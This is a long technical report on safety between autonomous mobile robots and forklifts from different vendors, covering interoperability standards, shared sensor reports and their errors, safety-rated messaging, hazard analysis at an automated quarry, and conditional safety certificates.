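VDA 5050 gives that job to a central fleet control. This avoids contradictory permissions and lets a single program find a deadlock that involves both vendors' robots. The MassRobotics group decided against central control at first and chose basic data that every company could easily adopt. Choi reports that Tom Ryden, the organisation's executive director, said every vendor has its own fleet management system and "it will be some time before there's a master control for all robots."

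Commercial interests probably play a part as well. The MassRobotics group included Vecna Robotics, Locus Robotics, Seegrid and MiR, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *MassRobotics Publishes World's First Open Source Autonomous Mobile Robot Interoperability Standards* (2021). A vendor that sells fleet control along with its robots has little reason to let a competitor provide that control. KIT argues that vendors also gain from a common interface, because they can sell robots to sites that already use another company's control and can add vehicles they don't make.

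The two standards have become more alike. VDA (2026) presents version 3.0 as a way for robots to plan their own detailed routes while the central system still influences traffic through zones and shared paths. Choi writes that MassRobotics and its partners announced in 2022 that they were working on a second version, which would keep too many robots from choosing the same route. He also notes that the two standards do not conflict, so one robot can use both.

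One program has to decide which robot enters a shared junction, but it does not need to assign jobs or plan routes for either fleet. The two vendors could keep their own fleet controls and both obey that program at junctions. Vendors seem more likely to accept this than a master control, and it would prevent most of the conflicts between robots that a master control would prevent there.

### Sharing what a robot intends to do

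Andrew Singletary, the head of 3Laws, and Daniel Theobald, who created the MassRobotics standard, want robots to communicate intention as well as status. TechNewsWorld reports that their working group is developing a common vocabulary of tasks that robots can use to describe what they are trying to do. The framework would be voluntary and would supplement existing fleet management and safety standards. Singletary says the hard part is making the vocabulary broad enough to fit the range of robots in use but narrow enough for vendors to implement easily.

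Both men have commercial ties to the field. Singletary's company sells robot-safety technology, and his part of the work covers safeguards that help prevent collisions. Theobald was chief executive of Vecna Robotics when the MassRobotics standard came out.

Knowing the other robot's task would help in places like Singletary's pharmaceutical plant, where one robot needs to get past another that is working. It would help much less at a blind crossing, because B's robot can't tell from "delivering a pallet to dock 4" whether the forklift will brake in the next two seconds. The paths and arrival times in VDA 5050 are more useful for that, if fleet control passes them on or acts on them.

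A robot's plan can also change after the robot has announced it. The forklift may announce that it plans to wait and then receive a new order to continue. Other robots can safely rely on the announcement only if it is a commitment with a time limit, like the permissions for release zones. A shared vocabulary would need to distinguish "I expect to wait" from "I will wait until 10:42:15".

### Evidence from multivendor trials

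There is little published evidence on whether these standards make mixed sites safer. The first public demonstration of the MassRobotics standard took place in 2021 at a FedEx laboratory in Memphis. Choi's account doesn't give the number of robots involved or how many encounters, stops or collisions occurred. Such a demonstration can show that robots from different vendors exchange messages, but not how often they stop or collide. When version 3.0 of VDA 5050 came out in April 2026, Andreas Scherb of the German engineering association VDMA said he was keen to see how well it would work in specific applications, according to VDA.

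A convincing safety trial would have to be large. If robots from two vendors meet at crossings 30,000 times without a collision, the site operator can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below about 1 in 10,000 meetings. At 500 meetings a day, that takes 60 days. With the 12 software updates a year in the earlier example, the robots' software would probably change before the trial ended.

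## Sharing observations between machines and trusting them

Suppose the two vendors agree on a message, missing from the main standards, that lets vendor B's robot report a detected person to vendor A's forklift. The forklift still has to decide whether to brake based on another machine's measurement.

### From one robot's sensor to another's brakes

The report goes through six steps, and each can fail in its own way.

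| Step | At the crossing | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software on B's robot picks out a person in its sensor data | It misses the person, or mistakes a stack of boxes for one |
| Description | The software records a type, position, speed and confidence | One vendor gives the object's centre, the other its nearest edge |
| Transmission | The radio carries the message to the forklift | The message arrives late, twice, out of order or not at all |
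| Alignment | The forklift converts the time and position to its own clock and map | The clocks or the maps disagree |
| Fusion | The forklift combines the report with its own data and other reports | It turns one person into two, or two into one |
| Decision | The forklift slows, stops or carries on | It ignores a true report or brakes for a false one |

Vendors need to agree carefully on how their machines describe what they observe. One vendor might classify a worker riding a pallet truck as a person and another as a vehicle. If a forklift's software relies on vehicles to give way, classifying the worker as a vehicle puts them at greater risk.

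The steps also take time. *CarlaNCAP* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), a simulation study of roadside cameras, counts a person as detected only after three camera frames in a row, to avoid false alarms. At ten frames a second, that takes about 0.3 s. If processing and transmission take another 0.2 s, the forklift travels 1 m at 2 m/s before it receives a usable warning, and then needs the 1.93 m calculated earlier to stop. The whole sequence lasts 2.13 s, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.4 m, so B's robot has to detect them at least that far before they reach the forklift's path. A robot that has followed the pedestrian down the aisle can probably do that, but one that has only just turned into the aisle may not.

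### Where the person is when the message arrives

If a message about an object moving at 2 m/s is 0.5 s old, the object is now 1 m from the reported position. Clock and map errors add to this position error. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the object is 10 m from the robot that reports it.

| Source of error | Size | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the message | 0.5 s | 1.00 m |
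| Difference between the clocks | 0.1 s | 0.20 m |
| Sender's error about its own position | 0.1 m | 0.10 m |
| Sender's error about its own heading | 1° | 0.17 m |
| Misalignment between the maps | 0.2 m | 0.20 m |
| Total, if all the errors point the same way | | 1.67 m |

That is more than half the width of a 3 m aisle. Such a message would not show whether somebody was in the forklift's path or still safely around the corner. The forklift could use it to slow down near the corner, but not to steer around the person.

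If the message includes speed and direction, the receiver can estimate where the object is now. *CoopTrack* (2025) tested this with a system that combines a vehicle's data with data from roadside sensors. A simulated delay of 500 ms cut detection accuracy by 15.3% and tracking accuracy by 31.8%. With motion prediction, the losses were 3.8% and 6.8%. These figures are averages, and prediction does not help in the worst case. If the object stops just after the measurement, the predicted position is 1 m too far ahead.

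Clock errors do more damage than the 0.20 m in the table suggests, because the receiver also uses the clocks to reject old messages. If the clock on B's robot is 0.4 s ahead, a message that is 0.5 s old appears only 0.1 s old.

Dwedar, Hafez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis*, built both precautions into a laboratory system. Their server discards data whose timestamps differ by more than a set tolerance, and tells the robots to hold or stop. It then enlarges every detected obstacle by a margin

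r = r_robot + r_loc + r_perc + r_delay + r_margin

whose terms cover the robot's own size, its position error, the perception error, the movement during the delay and a reserve. For a robot 1 m wide, half the width plus the 1.67 m above gives a margin of about 2.2 m. One person in the middle of a 3 m aisle would then close it completely, so the forklift could only wait.

### Combining several reports

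Position errors make it hard to tell how many people there are. If B's robot reports a person 1.2 m from where a second robot reports one, the forklift's software must either merge the reports or count two people. If it merges only reports that are very close together, it may count one person as two, which at worst causes unnecessary braking. If it merges too freely, it counts two people walking side by side as one, and the forklift may set off again when only the first has crossed. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026) describes a method for cars at a roundabout. The method divides the scene into a grid, estimates how likely each cell is to be occupied, and penalises unreliable data when reports conflict.

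The same observation can also reach the forklift by several routes. B's robot might send it directly while B's fleet control forwards a copy. If the forklift counts the copies as independent reports, it will overestimate how reliable the observation is, which is especially dangerous when the report is "clear".

Suppose a person is about to step out at one crossing in 20, and B's detector misses 5% of people and raises a false alarm at 10% of empty crossings. After one "clear", the odds that a person is there are

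(1/19) × (0.05/0.90) = 1/342

or about 2.9 in 1,000. With the costs used earlier, slowing is worthwhile above 2 in 1,000, so the forklift should still slow. If it counts the same "clear" twice, the calculated odds fall to about 1 in 6,000 and it drives through at full speed. The real chance of a person is still 2.9 in 1,000.

The receiver can discard copies of an observation if every message identifies the original sensor and the time of measurement. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of connected humanoid robots, recommends that shared estimates carry their source, scope, uncertainty and period of validity. But this information does not make reports from different robots independent. If two vendors use the same detection software, their robots may both miss the same crouching worker.

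Reports can also contradict each other. Malhotra and Saidi (2024), in *Summary Paper*, give the example of a robot dog that guides a visually impaired person across a junction. The dog and a small wheeled robot detect no pedestrian, but another wheeled robot, which is closer and has better sensors, detects one. The dog trusts the better-placed robot and stops, whereas a majority vote would have sent it across. Saidi (2023), in *Collective Reasoning for Safe Autonomous Systems*, points out that trusting the best-placed robot fails when that robot is wrong, and that a majority vote gives weight to robots with a poor view.

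At the crossing, the forklift's report shouldn't count, because the racking blocks its view of the side aisle. A report of "no person" is evidence only about the area the sensor could see, so the message has to describe that area too. Hitting somebody is much worse than slowing down, so one credible report of a person should normally outweigh several reports of "no person".

Confidence scores can also mislead when they come from different vendors. At a score of 0.8, vendor A's detections might be right 95% of the time and vendor B's only 60%. An integrator could run both vendors' software on the same recordings and convert the scores into measured error rates, but would have to repeat the test after relevant software updates.

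Even a well-calibrated confidence score may be a poor measure of danger. In the tests by Dwedar and colleagues, detection confidence explained about 9% of the variation in the system's own risk score, while distance to the nearest obstacle explained about 37%. The software recognised people at an average distance of 0.9 m with an average confidence of 0.87, and cabinets at a similar distance with an average confidence of 0.61. A safety margin that shrank as confidence rose would have been smaller around the people than around the cabinets. The tests used a single detection model, so they don't show how scores differ between vendors.

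### Faults that become dangerous when robots share data

Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat warn in *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, based on their work on automated quarries, that a failure that is harmless in one machine can cause an accident involving another machine that uses its data. The first machine's developers may not have classed the failure as safety-critical because it posed no danger in their own machine.

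Suppose B's robot has a heading error of 5°. The robot still avoids people, because it measures where they are relative to itself. But when it converts the position of a person 10 m away into map coordinates, the error shifts that position 0.87 m sideways. On the map, the person may appear to be inside the racking. The forklift's software could then discard the report as impossible and let the forklift continue at full speed.

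Before sharing any data, Vendor B would have to reassess its known faults for machines whose speed and software it may not know. The quarry researchers looked at late and incorrect messages as well as missing ones. Their example is a mission that reaches a vehicle on time and has the right length but contains the wrong positions or speeds. A check for lost or late messages would not catch this error.

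### Safety-rated messages over an ordinary network

Engineers can send safety signals over an ordinary network, including Wi-Fi, by treating it as a black channel. This means they don't trust anything between the two ends, including the radios, routers and message broker. Instead, safety-rated software at each end adds information to the messages and checks it.

| Fault in the network | Protection |
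|---|---|
| Message lost or link down | A timer at the receiver that triggers a safe response if no valid message arrives |
| Message late | A timestamp, or the same timer |
| Message repeated or out of order | A running number |
| Message from the wrong machine | Identifiers for sender and receiver |
| Message corrupted | A checksum |

The network itself then needs no safety approval, because the two ends detect its faults, but the ends must meet strict requirements. At reliability level "d", which ISO 3691-4 requires for detecting people, a safety function must fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Designers commonly allot 1% of that failure rate to communication.

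A longer timer causes fewer needless slowdowns but delays the forklift's reaction. Suppose the sender transmits every 0.05 s, 5% of messages are lost independently, and the forklift slows when four in a row are missing. The forklift will then slow about once every 2.3 hours with nothing wrong at the crossing. Waiting for a fifth missing message reduces this to about once every two days, but the forklift travels another 0.1 m before it reacts.

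An ordinary status message usually lacks some of these protections. More importantly, nothing specifies what the receiver must do when messages stop, so the forklift cannot rely on such a message for a safety function.

A vendor can't solve this just by sending the status message through a black channel, because the channel protects the message only in transit. If the software on B's robot misses the pedestrian, the forklift receives an intact message that omits the pedestrian. The safety scanner on B's robot is reliable enough, but it reports only that something is inside a short protective field. The camera software that recognises people further away usually has no safety rating. Both vendors would also need the same safety protocol and a way to link robots that meet for only a few seconds. Some researchers want robots to exchange safety certificates when they meet, so that the forklift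 could at least determine what it can rely on B's data for.

### False and manipulated messages

A faulty or compromised robot can also send false reports. Digital signatures let a receiver check which machine sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way, but not whether the message is true, because such a robot can sign its false reports.

The harm from a false message depends on how the receiver uses it. A false report of a person makes the forklift slow down unnecessarily, while a false "clear" could make it speed up towards somebody. The forklift is protected against a false "clear" if outside messages can only lower its speed, as with the warnings discussed earlier. False messages could still bring a site to a halt, with the blocked exits and rear-end collisions described earlier, so the forklift should usually slow gradually for an outside report and brake hard only for hazards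 its own sensors detect.

Receivers can also test reports against other evidence. If B's robot repeatedly reports people whom the forklift cannot find when it reaches the spot, the software can give those reports less weight and alert the site operator. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that every network-dependent function have a local fallback and that operators verify shared knowledge before it spreads through a fleet. They cite research in which a single compromised robot spread unsafe actions through a team controlled by language models. The use of language models matters because free-form messages can contain instructions as well as observations. A fixed message with a position and a type gives an attacker fewer options.

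### What simulations found

The clearest evidence that sharing observations prevents collisions comes from simulated road junctions. In *VAST*, Ito and Azumi (2026) generated hazardous encounters for an automated car at a junction where buildings blocked its view, and ran them with and without shared data about hidden vehicles and pedestrians. The car collided in 78% of runs without the data and 40% with it.

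Both rates are high because the scenarios were meant to be hazardous. The simulator supplied exact positions, with no delay, lost messages or sensor errors, so a real system would probably do worse. Even with this information, the car collided in two of every five runs, perhaps because it sometimes had too little time to react or because its driving software made poor use of the information.

Gamerdinger and colleagues simulated 12 sensor units on lamp posts and traffic lights, and worked out whether each would have detected a person early enough for a car to brake. When a wall hid a cyclist, the car's own sensors detected the cyclist early enough in about 33% of cases. Two of the roadside cameras each raised this to 100%, and others to about 80%. When parked vehicles hid a pedestrian, the car alone succeeded in about 66% of cases, and four cameras that faced the approach roads did not improve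 this. With a cyclist in plain view ahead, the car avoided every collision without help. The study assumed that communication and processing took only 25 ms in total.

*SwarmDrive* (2026) studied packet loss among simulated cars that coordinate by radio at a junction with blocked views. The success rate fell gradually, from 95.3% with no loss to 90.6% at 10% loss and 76.9% at 40%. Loss rose from 6.6% with four cars to 18.6% with eight, because the cars competed for the radio channel. A large fleet could therefore make its own warnings less reliable.

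Researchers have no generally accepted test for such failures. *AgentComm-Bench* (2026) proposes one that covers delay, packet loss, outdated memory and conflicting sensor data, but so far it runs in a simple grid world.

### What recorded drives found

In *CooperScene*, Wu, Mo and colleagues (2026) used real vehicles and radios. They fitted three cars with the same sensor kit and put a similar kit, without a camera, on a traffic-light pole. They drove through junctions, motorway ramps and car parks while measuring how much data the radios could carry, then ran detection programs on the recordings. Accuracy is scored from 0 to 1, and a detection counts if its outline overlaps the real object by at least half. These results are for one car receiving data from the other two and the roadside unit.

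| Method | Data per frame | Time to send it | Accuracy, unlimited network | Accuracy, real radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet | 30 MB | 107 s | 0.75 | 0.23 |
| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 0.73 | 0.61 |

A car without shared data scored between 0.18 and 0.24. On a real radio, V2VNet therefore lost almost all the benefit of sharing, while CoSDH kept most of it by sending much less data. Extra partners could also lower the score. V2VNet scored 0.33 when the car received data only from the roadside unit, and 0.23 when it received data from all partners.

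When Wu and colleagues sent so little data that the radio had spare capacity, delay and packet loss still reduced accuracy. Even CoSDH's 0.9 s would be too slow at a blind crossing, where a forklift travels 1.8 m in that time.

*Assemble the Puzzle* (2025) reports much better figures for a method that selects which sensor data are worth sending. It used real driving recordings, including those from *CooperScene*, and gives a time of 45 ms from laser measurement to combined detection over a 1.6 Mbit/s link. When the researchers randomly dropped 30% of the data packets, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points out of 100. However, random losses are a milder test than racking that blocks every packet.

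A warehouse robot could avoid most of the bandwidth problem by sending a list of detected objects instead of raw sensor data. Twenty objects at 50 bytes each come to 1 kB, which takes 5 ms to send at 1.6 Mbit/s. But the receiver cannot use the list to find a person the sender's software missed, whereas combining raw data from two robots might reveal that person.

These results support sharing, but they measure detection on recordings, and no vehicle braked because of the shared data. The labels in *CooperScene* cover only cars, so its scores don't measure pedestrian detection. All its cars also had the same sensors and carefully synchronised clocks, which vendors A and B would have to arrange between them.

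### Robots from different makers

There is much less evidence from mixed groups of robots. Dwedar and colleagues paired a Unitree robot dog, which has a camera, with a small research car, which does not. A central server used the dog's images to work out which areas were safe, then approved or withheld each robot's next movement. In 65 s of recorded operation, the server withheld movement in about 60% of decision cycles, including every cycle in front of a staircase.

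The test shows that one robot can act on data from another maker's camera, at least in a laboratory where one team wrote the software that connects them. It does not measure how much safer the sharing made the robots, because the researchers planned but did not run a comparison in which the car received no shared data. They estimate the total delay at 1.2 s, most of it from the AI models that interpret the images and suggest actions. That may be acceptable at the test's average speed of 0.09 m/s, but at 2 m/s a robot would travel 2.4 m during the delay.

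*Multi-Robot Coordination in V2X Environments* (Arockiasamy and Vinel, May 2026) proposes a dedicated message for robots in road traffic, called the Robot Awareness Message. It contains the robot's position, movement, type, role, task progress and battery level, and whether a person is controlling it. It can also describe nearby pedestrians whom the robot has detected, including where they are likely to go. The pedestrians don't need to carry a device, whereas they would under the MassRobotics standard. A second message carries commands between robots that have agreed to work together under one leader.

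The researchers argue that existing European traffic messages are poorly suited to a robot reporting on a group of pedestrians. One of them already lets vehicles share detected objects, but it can't express a robot's role or task, and separate reports for everyone in a crowd would load the radio channel. The new message can describe the whole group at once. Pedestrians who carry transmitters then stop sending their own positions, which cut channel load by up to 16.3% in simulation. The simulation did not measure the safety risk this creates. If the robot fails, drivers and vehicles get no reports about that group until the pedestrians' own devices start transmitting again.

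In a demonstration without live traffic, a humanoid robot from PAL Robotics and a Unitree robot dog used the messages to escort a pedestrian across a road. The humanoid detected the pedestrian, asked for help and took the lead, and the dog walked the person across. Over five trials, commands for the first movement took an average of 0.07 s to arrive, and commands for the second took 0.13 s. The second figure varied by about 0.10 s, so five trials are too few to establish a worst case. The trials show that robots from two makers can exchange such messages, but they did not test whether an approaching vehicle would brake.

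### Sensors that the site operator installs

A site operator can put a camera or laser scanner above the crossing to cover both aisles all day, whereas a robot covers the side aisle only when it is there.

Arockiasamy and Vinel simulated pedestrian coverage on a grid of nine junctions, with robots that could detect people up to 15 m away. One robot at the central junction covered pedestrians for about 5–6% of their travel time, and nine robots, one at each junction, covered them for about 17–18%. The robots stood still, so fixed sensors with the same range would have provided the same coverage. The researchers value robots because they can move to places such as temporary school crossings. This mobility is less useful in a warehouse, where the blind corners don't move.

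| | Robots share what they detect | Site-installed sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Wherever a robot happens to be | The same area all the time |
| Position error | Includes the moving sender's own error | Depends on a fixed installation, until something knocks it |
| No message | The robot may be absent, out of range or faulty | A fault, if the sensor should report continuously |
| Changes on the site | Robots may see around new obstacles | New stock can block the view |
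| Needed from vendors | Both must support the exchange | Each must accept the site's signal |

The earlier rule of slowing unless a fresh "clear" arrives also depends on constant coverage. But fixed sensors aren't better everywhere. In *CooperScene*, CoSDH scored 0.47 on the real radio when one car received data from another car, and 0.43 when it received data from the roadside unit. The results in *CarlaNCAP* also depended heavily on where the cameras pointed. An installer should test each fixed sensor with people walking every route into the crossing, including close to the racking.

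A site system can also reduce double counting. In *ITS Fairy* (2026), vehicles report what they detect to a roadside system, which uses those reports to choose what to send back. The vehicles are designed to ignore direct messages from one another. At the crossing, such a system could alert the forklift to the pedestrian without repeating objects the forklift had already reported. The system would also be a single point of failure, so the forklift would need to slow down whenever it stopped receiving transmissions.

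Commercial products are beginning to share observations between machines. NVIDIA's *Robot Safety* describes cameras around a building that can slow or stop robots when somebody enters a protected area and allow higher speeds when it is empty. The company says that TÜV Rheinland successfully inspected a safety concept for an autonomous forklift that loads trailers under such cameras. An inspected concept is weaker evidence of safety than a certified installation, and NVIDIA, which sells the technology, gives no measurements of collisions or false stops. Because robots may move faster when these cameras report an empty area, the cameras and their software need to be as reliable as the robot's own scanner.

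In either case, vendor A has to provide an input on the forklift that accepts the signal. The site operator normally cannot add one alone.

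## Finding interaction hazards and checking safety promises between machines

Before a site relies on signals between machines from different vendors, engineers have to find the hazards that those signals should prevent. They can analyse the whole group of machines before it starts work. They can also have the machines exchange safety promises and check them during operation. Researchers have tried the first approach in detail on the Electric Site, a research project in which Volvo Construction Equipment automated rock transport at a quarry.

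### Why assessing each machine misses hazards

In a conventional hazard assessment, assessors list the functions of one machine and work out how each could fail. They then rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how likely it is and whether people could avoid it. In its final report on the quarry, the SUCCESS Project Team (2020) explains that the rating for avoidability often depends on a driver. Assessors can treat a hazard as less critical if the driver can press an emergency button, but a driverless machine has nobody on board to press it.

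Two of the usual methods also focus on failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers consider each component and work out what would happen if it failed. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back to the failures that could combine to cause it. At the warehouse crossing, nothing has failed, so both vendors could complete a flawless FMEA and still miss the danger.

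### STPA, worked on a change of control

At the quarry, up to eight driverless haulers carry crushed rock from one crusher to another. People drive the excavator and the wheel loader. Fleet control sends the haulers their missions, but a worker with a handheld remote control can take over one hauler at a time, for example to remove it for repair.

Baumgart and Punnekkat, in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, analyse this handover with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by Nancy Leveson. STPA looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. It can therefore reveal dangerous interactions between components that work correctly, which is why *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses it for an assistive robot. The method has four steps:

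1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the handover, they chose two losses, harm to people and damage to equipment. They listed four hazards: a hauler gets too close to people, enters a dangerous area, crushes somebody, or cannot slow down and stop properly.
2. They draw a control structure, which is a diagram of who commands whom. The remote operator asks fleet control for a particular hauler. If fleet control agrees, it sends the hauler an "approve checkout" command, and the hauler then accepts commands from the remote.
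3. They put four questions to each command. Is it dangerous if the command is missing? If it comes when it shouldn't? If it comes too early, too late or out of order? If it stops too soon or lasts too long?
4. For each unsafe command, they look for possible causes.

For example, if the "approve checkout" command never arrives, the hauler stays under fleet control and nobody is in danger. If fleet control sends the command by mistake during normal work, the hauler switches to remote control although no remote is connected to it. It could then be moving with nobody in control, which could lead to any of the four hazards. The cause might be a software fault in fleet control or a transmission error.

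Baumgart and Punnekkat found 15 such unsafe control actions in a first brainstorming session, for a simplified version of a single procedure.

### A hazard made of correct commands

STPA examines one command at a time, so it can miss hazards that arise from a sequence of commands. The SUCCESS Project Team looked for such hazards with Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between circles that represent states. The team drew separate nets for the hauler, the remote, and fleet control, then joined them and ran the combined net as a simulation.

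In one run, the hauler had a token in both "autonomous" and "remote". A real hauler cannot be in both modes, but the impossible result led the researchers to a sequence that could happen:

1. The operator hands the hauler back to fleet control by mistake.
2. Fleet control orders the hauler to switch to autonomous mode.
3. The operator notices the mistake and immediately asks for the hauler again.
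4. Fleet control sends a second order while the first is still on its way or in progress.

The hauler may end up in the wrong mode, depending on how it handles the two commands. Each command is legitimate on its own, so the table of unsafe control actions has no entry for the combination.

The wrong mode matters because the controller connected to a hauler determines who can stop it in an emergency, as Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat explain in *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*. An operator who believes the hauler is under remote control could therefore walk up to it with an emergency button that has no effect on it.

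The simulation found a possible design flaw for engineers to check. It used only two states for the hauler, and the researchers had to adjust the joined net by hand until the normal procedure worked. They say it is hard to show that such a net is correct.

### Guide words and fault trees

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) uses a list of guide words, such as "late", "no" and "incorrect". The method comes from the chemical industry, where analysts apply the words to flows and pressures. Muram, Javed and Punnekkat (2019), in *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA for Advanced Quarry Production*, applied them to eight systems at the quarry, including the messages between machines. Three of their entries show how this works:

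| Guide word | What goes wrong | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | The wheel loader's position arrives late | Downtime, lost GPS signal or tampering | A hauler gets too close to another machine |
| No | The position never reaches the hauler | Network failure or hauler out of range | The same, or an injury |
| Incorrect | A hauler receives the wrong mission or route | Somebody gives the wrong command | The hauler enters an area where people are working |

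The published extract has 18 entries, and the paper does not give the total number. Muram and colleagues then used the results to build fault trees, with an injury, machine damage or a failed mission at the top. One branch of the injury tree runs down through a communication failure and an incorrect mission to a wrong command from a person. They consider communication failure the most vulnerable point, but this is a judgement because the trees contain no probabilities.

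Some of the remedies are weak. To address the hazard of a wrong mission, Muram and colleagues recommend an efficient networking protocol, but if somebody chose the wrong route, the protocol would still deliver it.

An analyst also needs something to apply the guide words to. The machines from vendors A and B exchange no messages at the crossing, so a table of their messages would be empty. The analyst would first have to think of a message that ought to exist, such as one from B's robot to the forklift reporting a person, and then apply "no" to it.

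The SUCCESS team simulated two haulers to test the effects of wrong missions. In the first run, the missions were correct and both haulers finished their rounds. In the second, one hauler received a wrong section of route and had to find an unplanned way back. It finished late without hitting anything, but people might have been working on the new route. In the third, a wrong section put one hauler head-on with the other on a fast stretch, and they collided despite having collision avoidance because there was too little time to brake.

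The project's table gives the speed on that stretch as 50 m/s (180 km/h), which looks like a typo for 50 km/h. If the simulator did use 50 m/s, real haulers would have been much more likely to stop than the simulated ones.

### SafeSoS and the choice between two designs

SafeSoS is a process for collecting the information such an analysis needs. Javed, Muram and Punnekkat describe its three levels in *Controlling interactions with other systems*. The macro level covers the site's boundary, surroundings, tasks and possible losses, which analysts gather from developers and others with a stake in the site. The meso level covers how machines and people interact, using information from system designers and safety engineers. The micro level covers the inside of each machine, which only its own engineers can properly describe.

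Baumgart and colleagues used the meso level to compare two designs for the quarry's handover. In the first, the remote asks fleet control for the hauler. In the second, the remote asks the hauler directly, and the hauler asks fleet control for permission to leave the fleet. As they describe it, the first design needs five messages between machines and the second needs four.

The researchers applied FMEA to the machines and HAZOP guide words to the messages, and rated the severity of each effect from 1 to 10. For example, a single flipped bit in a hauler's number could make the wrong hauler respond to the remote. They rated this a 9 if the hauler is in an area where people work or repair machines, and a 6 if it is at a charger, because it damages the charger and stops production.

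The second design has fewer messages that can go wrong, but a faulty hauler could send a request to leave the fleet when nobody wants it to. Both designs share a more serious problem. If the procedure stalls after fleet control releases the hauler but before the remote connects, the hauler may not be connected to any emergency stop. Finding this problem in a diagram costs much less than finding it after the machine is built.

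### Which hazards the methods find

The quarry researchers sorted hazards by a classification from Patrick Redmond, who studied hazards in military systems-of-systems. He argues that connecting a machine to others leaves its possible accidents the same but can add new causes. The researchers report which of these causes their methods can find:

| Type of hazard | Meaning | STPA | FMEA with HAZOP, from message diagrams |
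|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | A failure in one machine causes an accident in another | Yes | Yes, among the machines in the diagram |
| Interoperability | Sender and receiver understand a message differently | Yes, with an extra guide word | Some |
| Resource | Machines depend on something shared, such as a radio network | Not directly | Yes |
| Reconfiguration | Routes, tasks or machines change | To a limited extent | Not among those listed |
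| Proximity | Machines work in the same space | Not directly | Not among those listed |

The blind crossing belongs mainly in the last row. A control structure shows who commands whom, but not the racking. To find the crossing, an integrator would have to add a floor plan with every vendor's routes, mark where the routes meet, and work out what each machine can see from those points. This is slow work, but it needs no confidential information because the integrator can walk the floor.

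Baumgart and colleagues report that they had trouble completing both FMEA and STPA at the quarry because of the complexity and the work involved. The engineers' blueprints contained too many signals, yet left out some that mattered, such as a manager's hand wave. The researchers therefore represented each machine as one box, wrote down how people would use it, and kept only the signals that those uses required. They also added a check for simultaneous changes.

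That last check takes a lot of work. With 12 messages and four questions each, STPA requires 48 answers. If the analysts also consider every pair of messages going wrong together, they need 1,056 more, because there are 66 pairs with 16 combinations each. A software update or a new route can then make some of the answers wrong.

The quarry work shows that these methods can find hazards that are easy to overlook. The studies contain no accident or near-miss figures to compare, so they are not evidence that the methods make a site safer. They also cover only one site, where the analysts had unusually good access. Volvo's own engineers took part, the haulers and their control came from the same project, and the analysts could look at the blueprints. An integrator working with two competing vendors would start with much less access.

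### Certificates with conditions

A fixed safety assessment made before deployment has to assume the worst about anything that may change later. If B's robot might sometimes have no help at the crossing, the assessment must limit the robot's speed as though it never had any. *Conditional safety certificates*, or ConSerts, let the limit depend on the safety guarantees that other machines can currently provide.

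*Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes ConSerts, which state what a machine guarantees and what it requires from others in return. Experts check the argument behind each ConSert before issuing it, as they would for an ordinary certificate. During operation, software only checks which of the approved conditions hold.

*Overture*, an introduction to ConSerts from Fraunhofer IESE, the German research institute that develops them, describes their parts. A *guarantee* is a promise the machine makes to other machines, and a *demand* is a promise it needs from them. *Runtime evidence* is something the machine can check itself or that a person has confirmed, such as an approved installation. Each guarantee depends on demands and evidence combined with "and" and "or".

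When somebody combines the machines, the software checks the certificates to see whether the guarantees could ever satisfy the demands. It then checks repeatedly, while the machines run, whether they currently do. An unknown reading counts as false in the monitoring code that Fraunhofer IESE shows, so a dead sensor cannot support a guarantee.

In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a baler can control the speed and steering of a tractor from another manufacturer that pulls it. The baler's maker doesn't know how safe every tractor's functions are, so the baler's certificate states what the baler requires of the tractor. If the tractor guarantees less, the baler can, for instance, lower the maximum speed. Schneider and colleagues assume the manufacturers have agreed that the maker of the baling application is responsible for the whole combination.

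### A conditional promise at the crossing

Suppose vendor A's forklift is standing at a loading point where its sensors cover the main aisle on both sides of the crossing. Vendor B's robot approaches from the side aisle and cannot see past the racking. Using only its own sensors, it has to slow to about 0.5 m/s, as calculated earlier.

Fraunhofer IESE expresses this kind of promise as a time. The forklift guarantees that nobody can reach the robot's path within a certain number of seconds, and the robot requires that time to be at least as long as it needs to stop. At 2 m/s, with the reaction time and braking used throughout, the robot needs 1.63 s to stop.

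The forklift must cover enough of the aisle to give that much warning. Its detection takes 0.115 s if it requires two scans of 0.04 s and then 0.035 s of processing. Suppose the robot accepts messages up to 0.2 s old, people walk at 1.6 m/s and the sensor may be wrong by 0.1 m. The length of aisle that the forklift must watch on each side is then

L = 1.6 × (stopping time + 0.115 + 0.2) + 0.1

which gives the following variants for B's certificate.

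| B's maximum speed | Time B needs to stop | Aisle A must watch on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.63 s | None; B relies on its own sensors |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.97 s | 2.2 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.30 s | 2.7 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.63 s | 3.2 m |

An allowance for somebody reaching forward could add up to 1.2 m to these lengths.

If the forklift finishes loading and drives off while B's robot is approaching at 2 m/s, the guarantees stop. The robot begins to respond once the last guarantee is 0.2 s old, and 1.3 s later it has slowed to 0.5 m/s and can rely on its own sensors again. It responds the same way if the radio fails or a person walks into the watched part of the aisle. By the earlier estimate for a fully loaded MiR250, the forklift's promise saves 3.8 s per crossing because the robot doesn't have to slow to 0.5 m/s.

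Fraunhofer IESE's monitor takes a majority vote of its readings, so that one bad reading doesn't cancel a guarantee. With three readings taken 0.05 s apart, this can delay the response by another 0.05 s, and the robot travels 0.1 m further. The designers have to include that in the demand, or the arrangement could still be unsafe.

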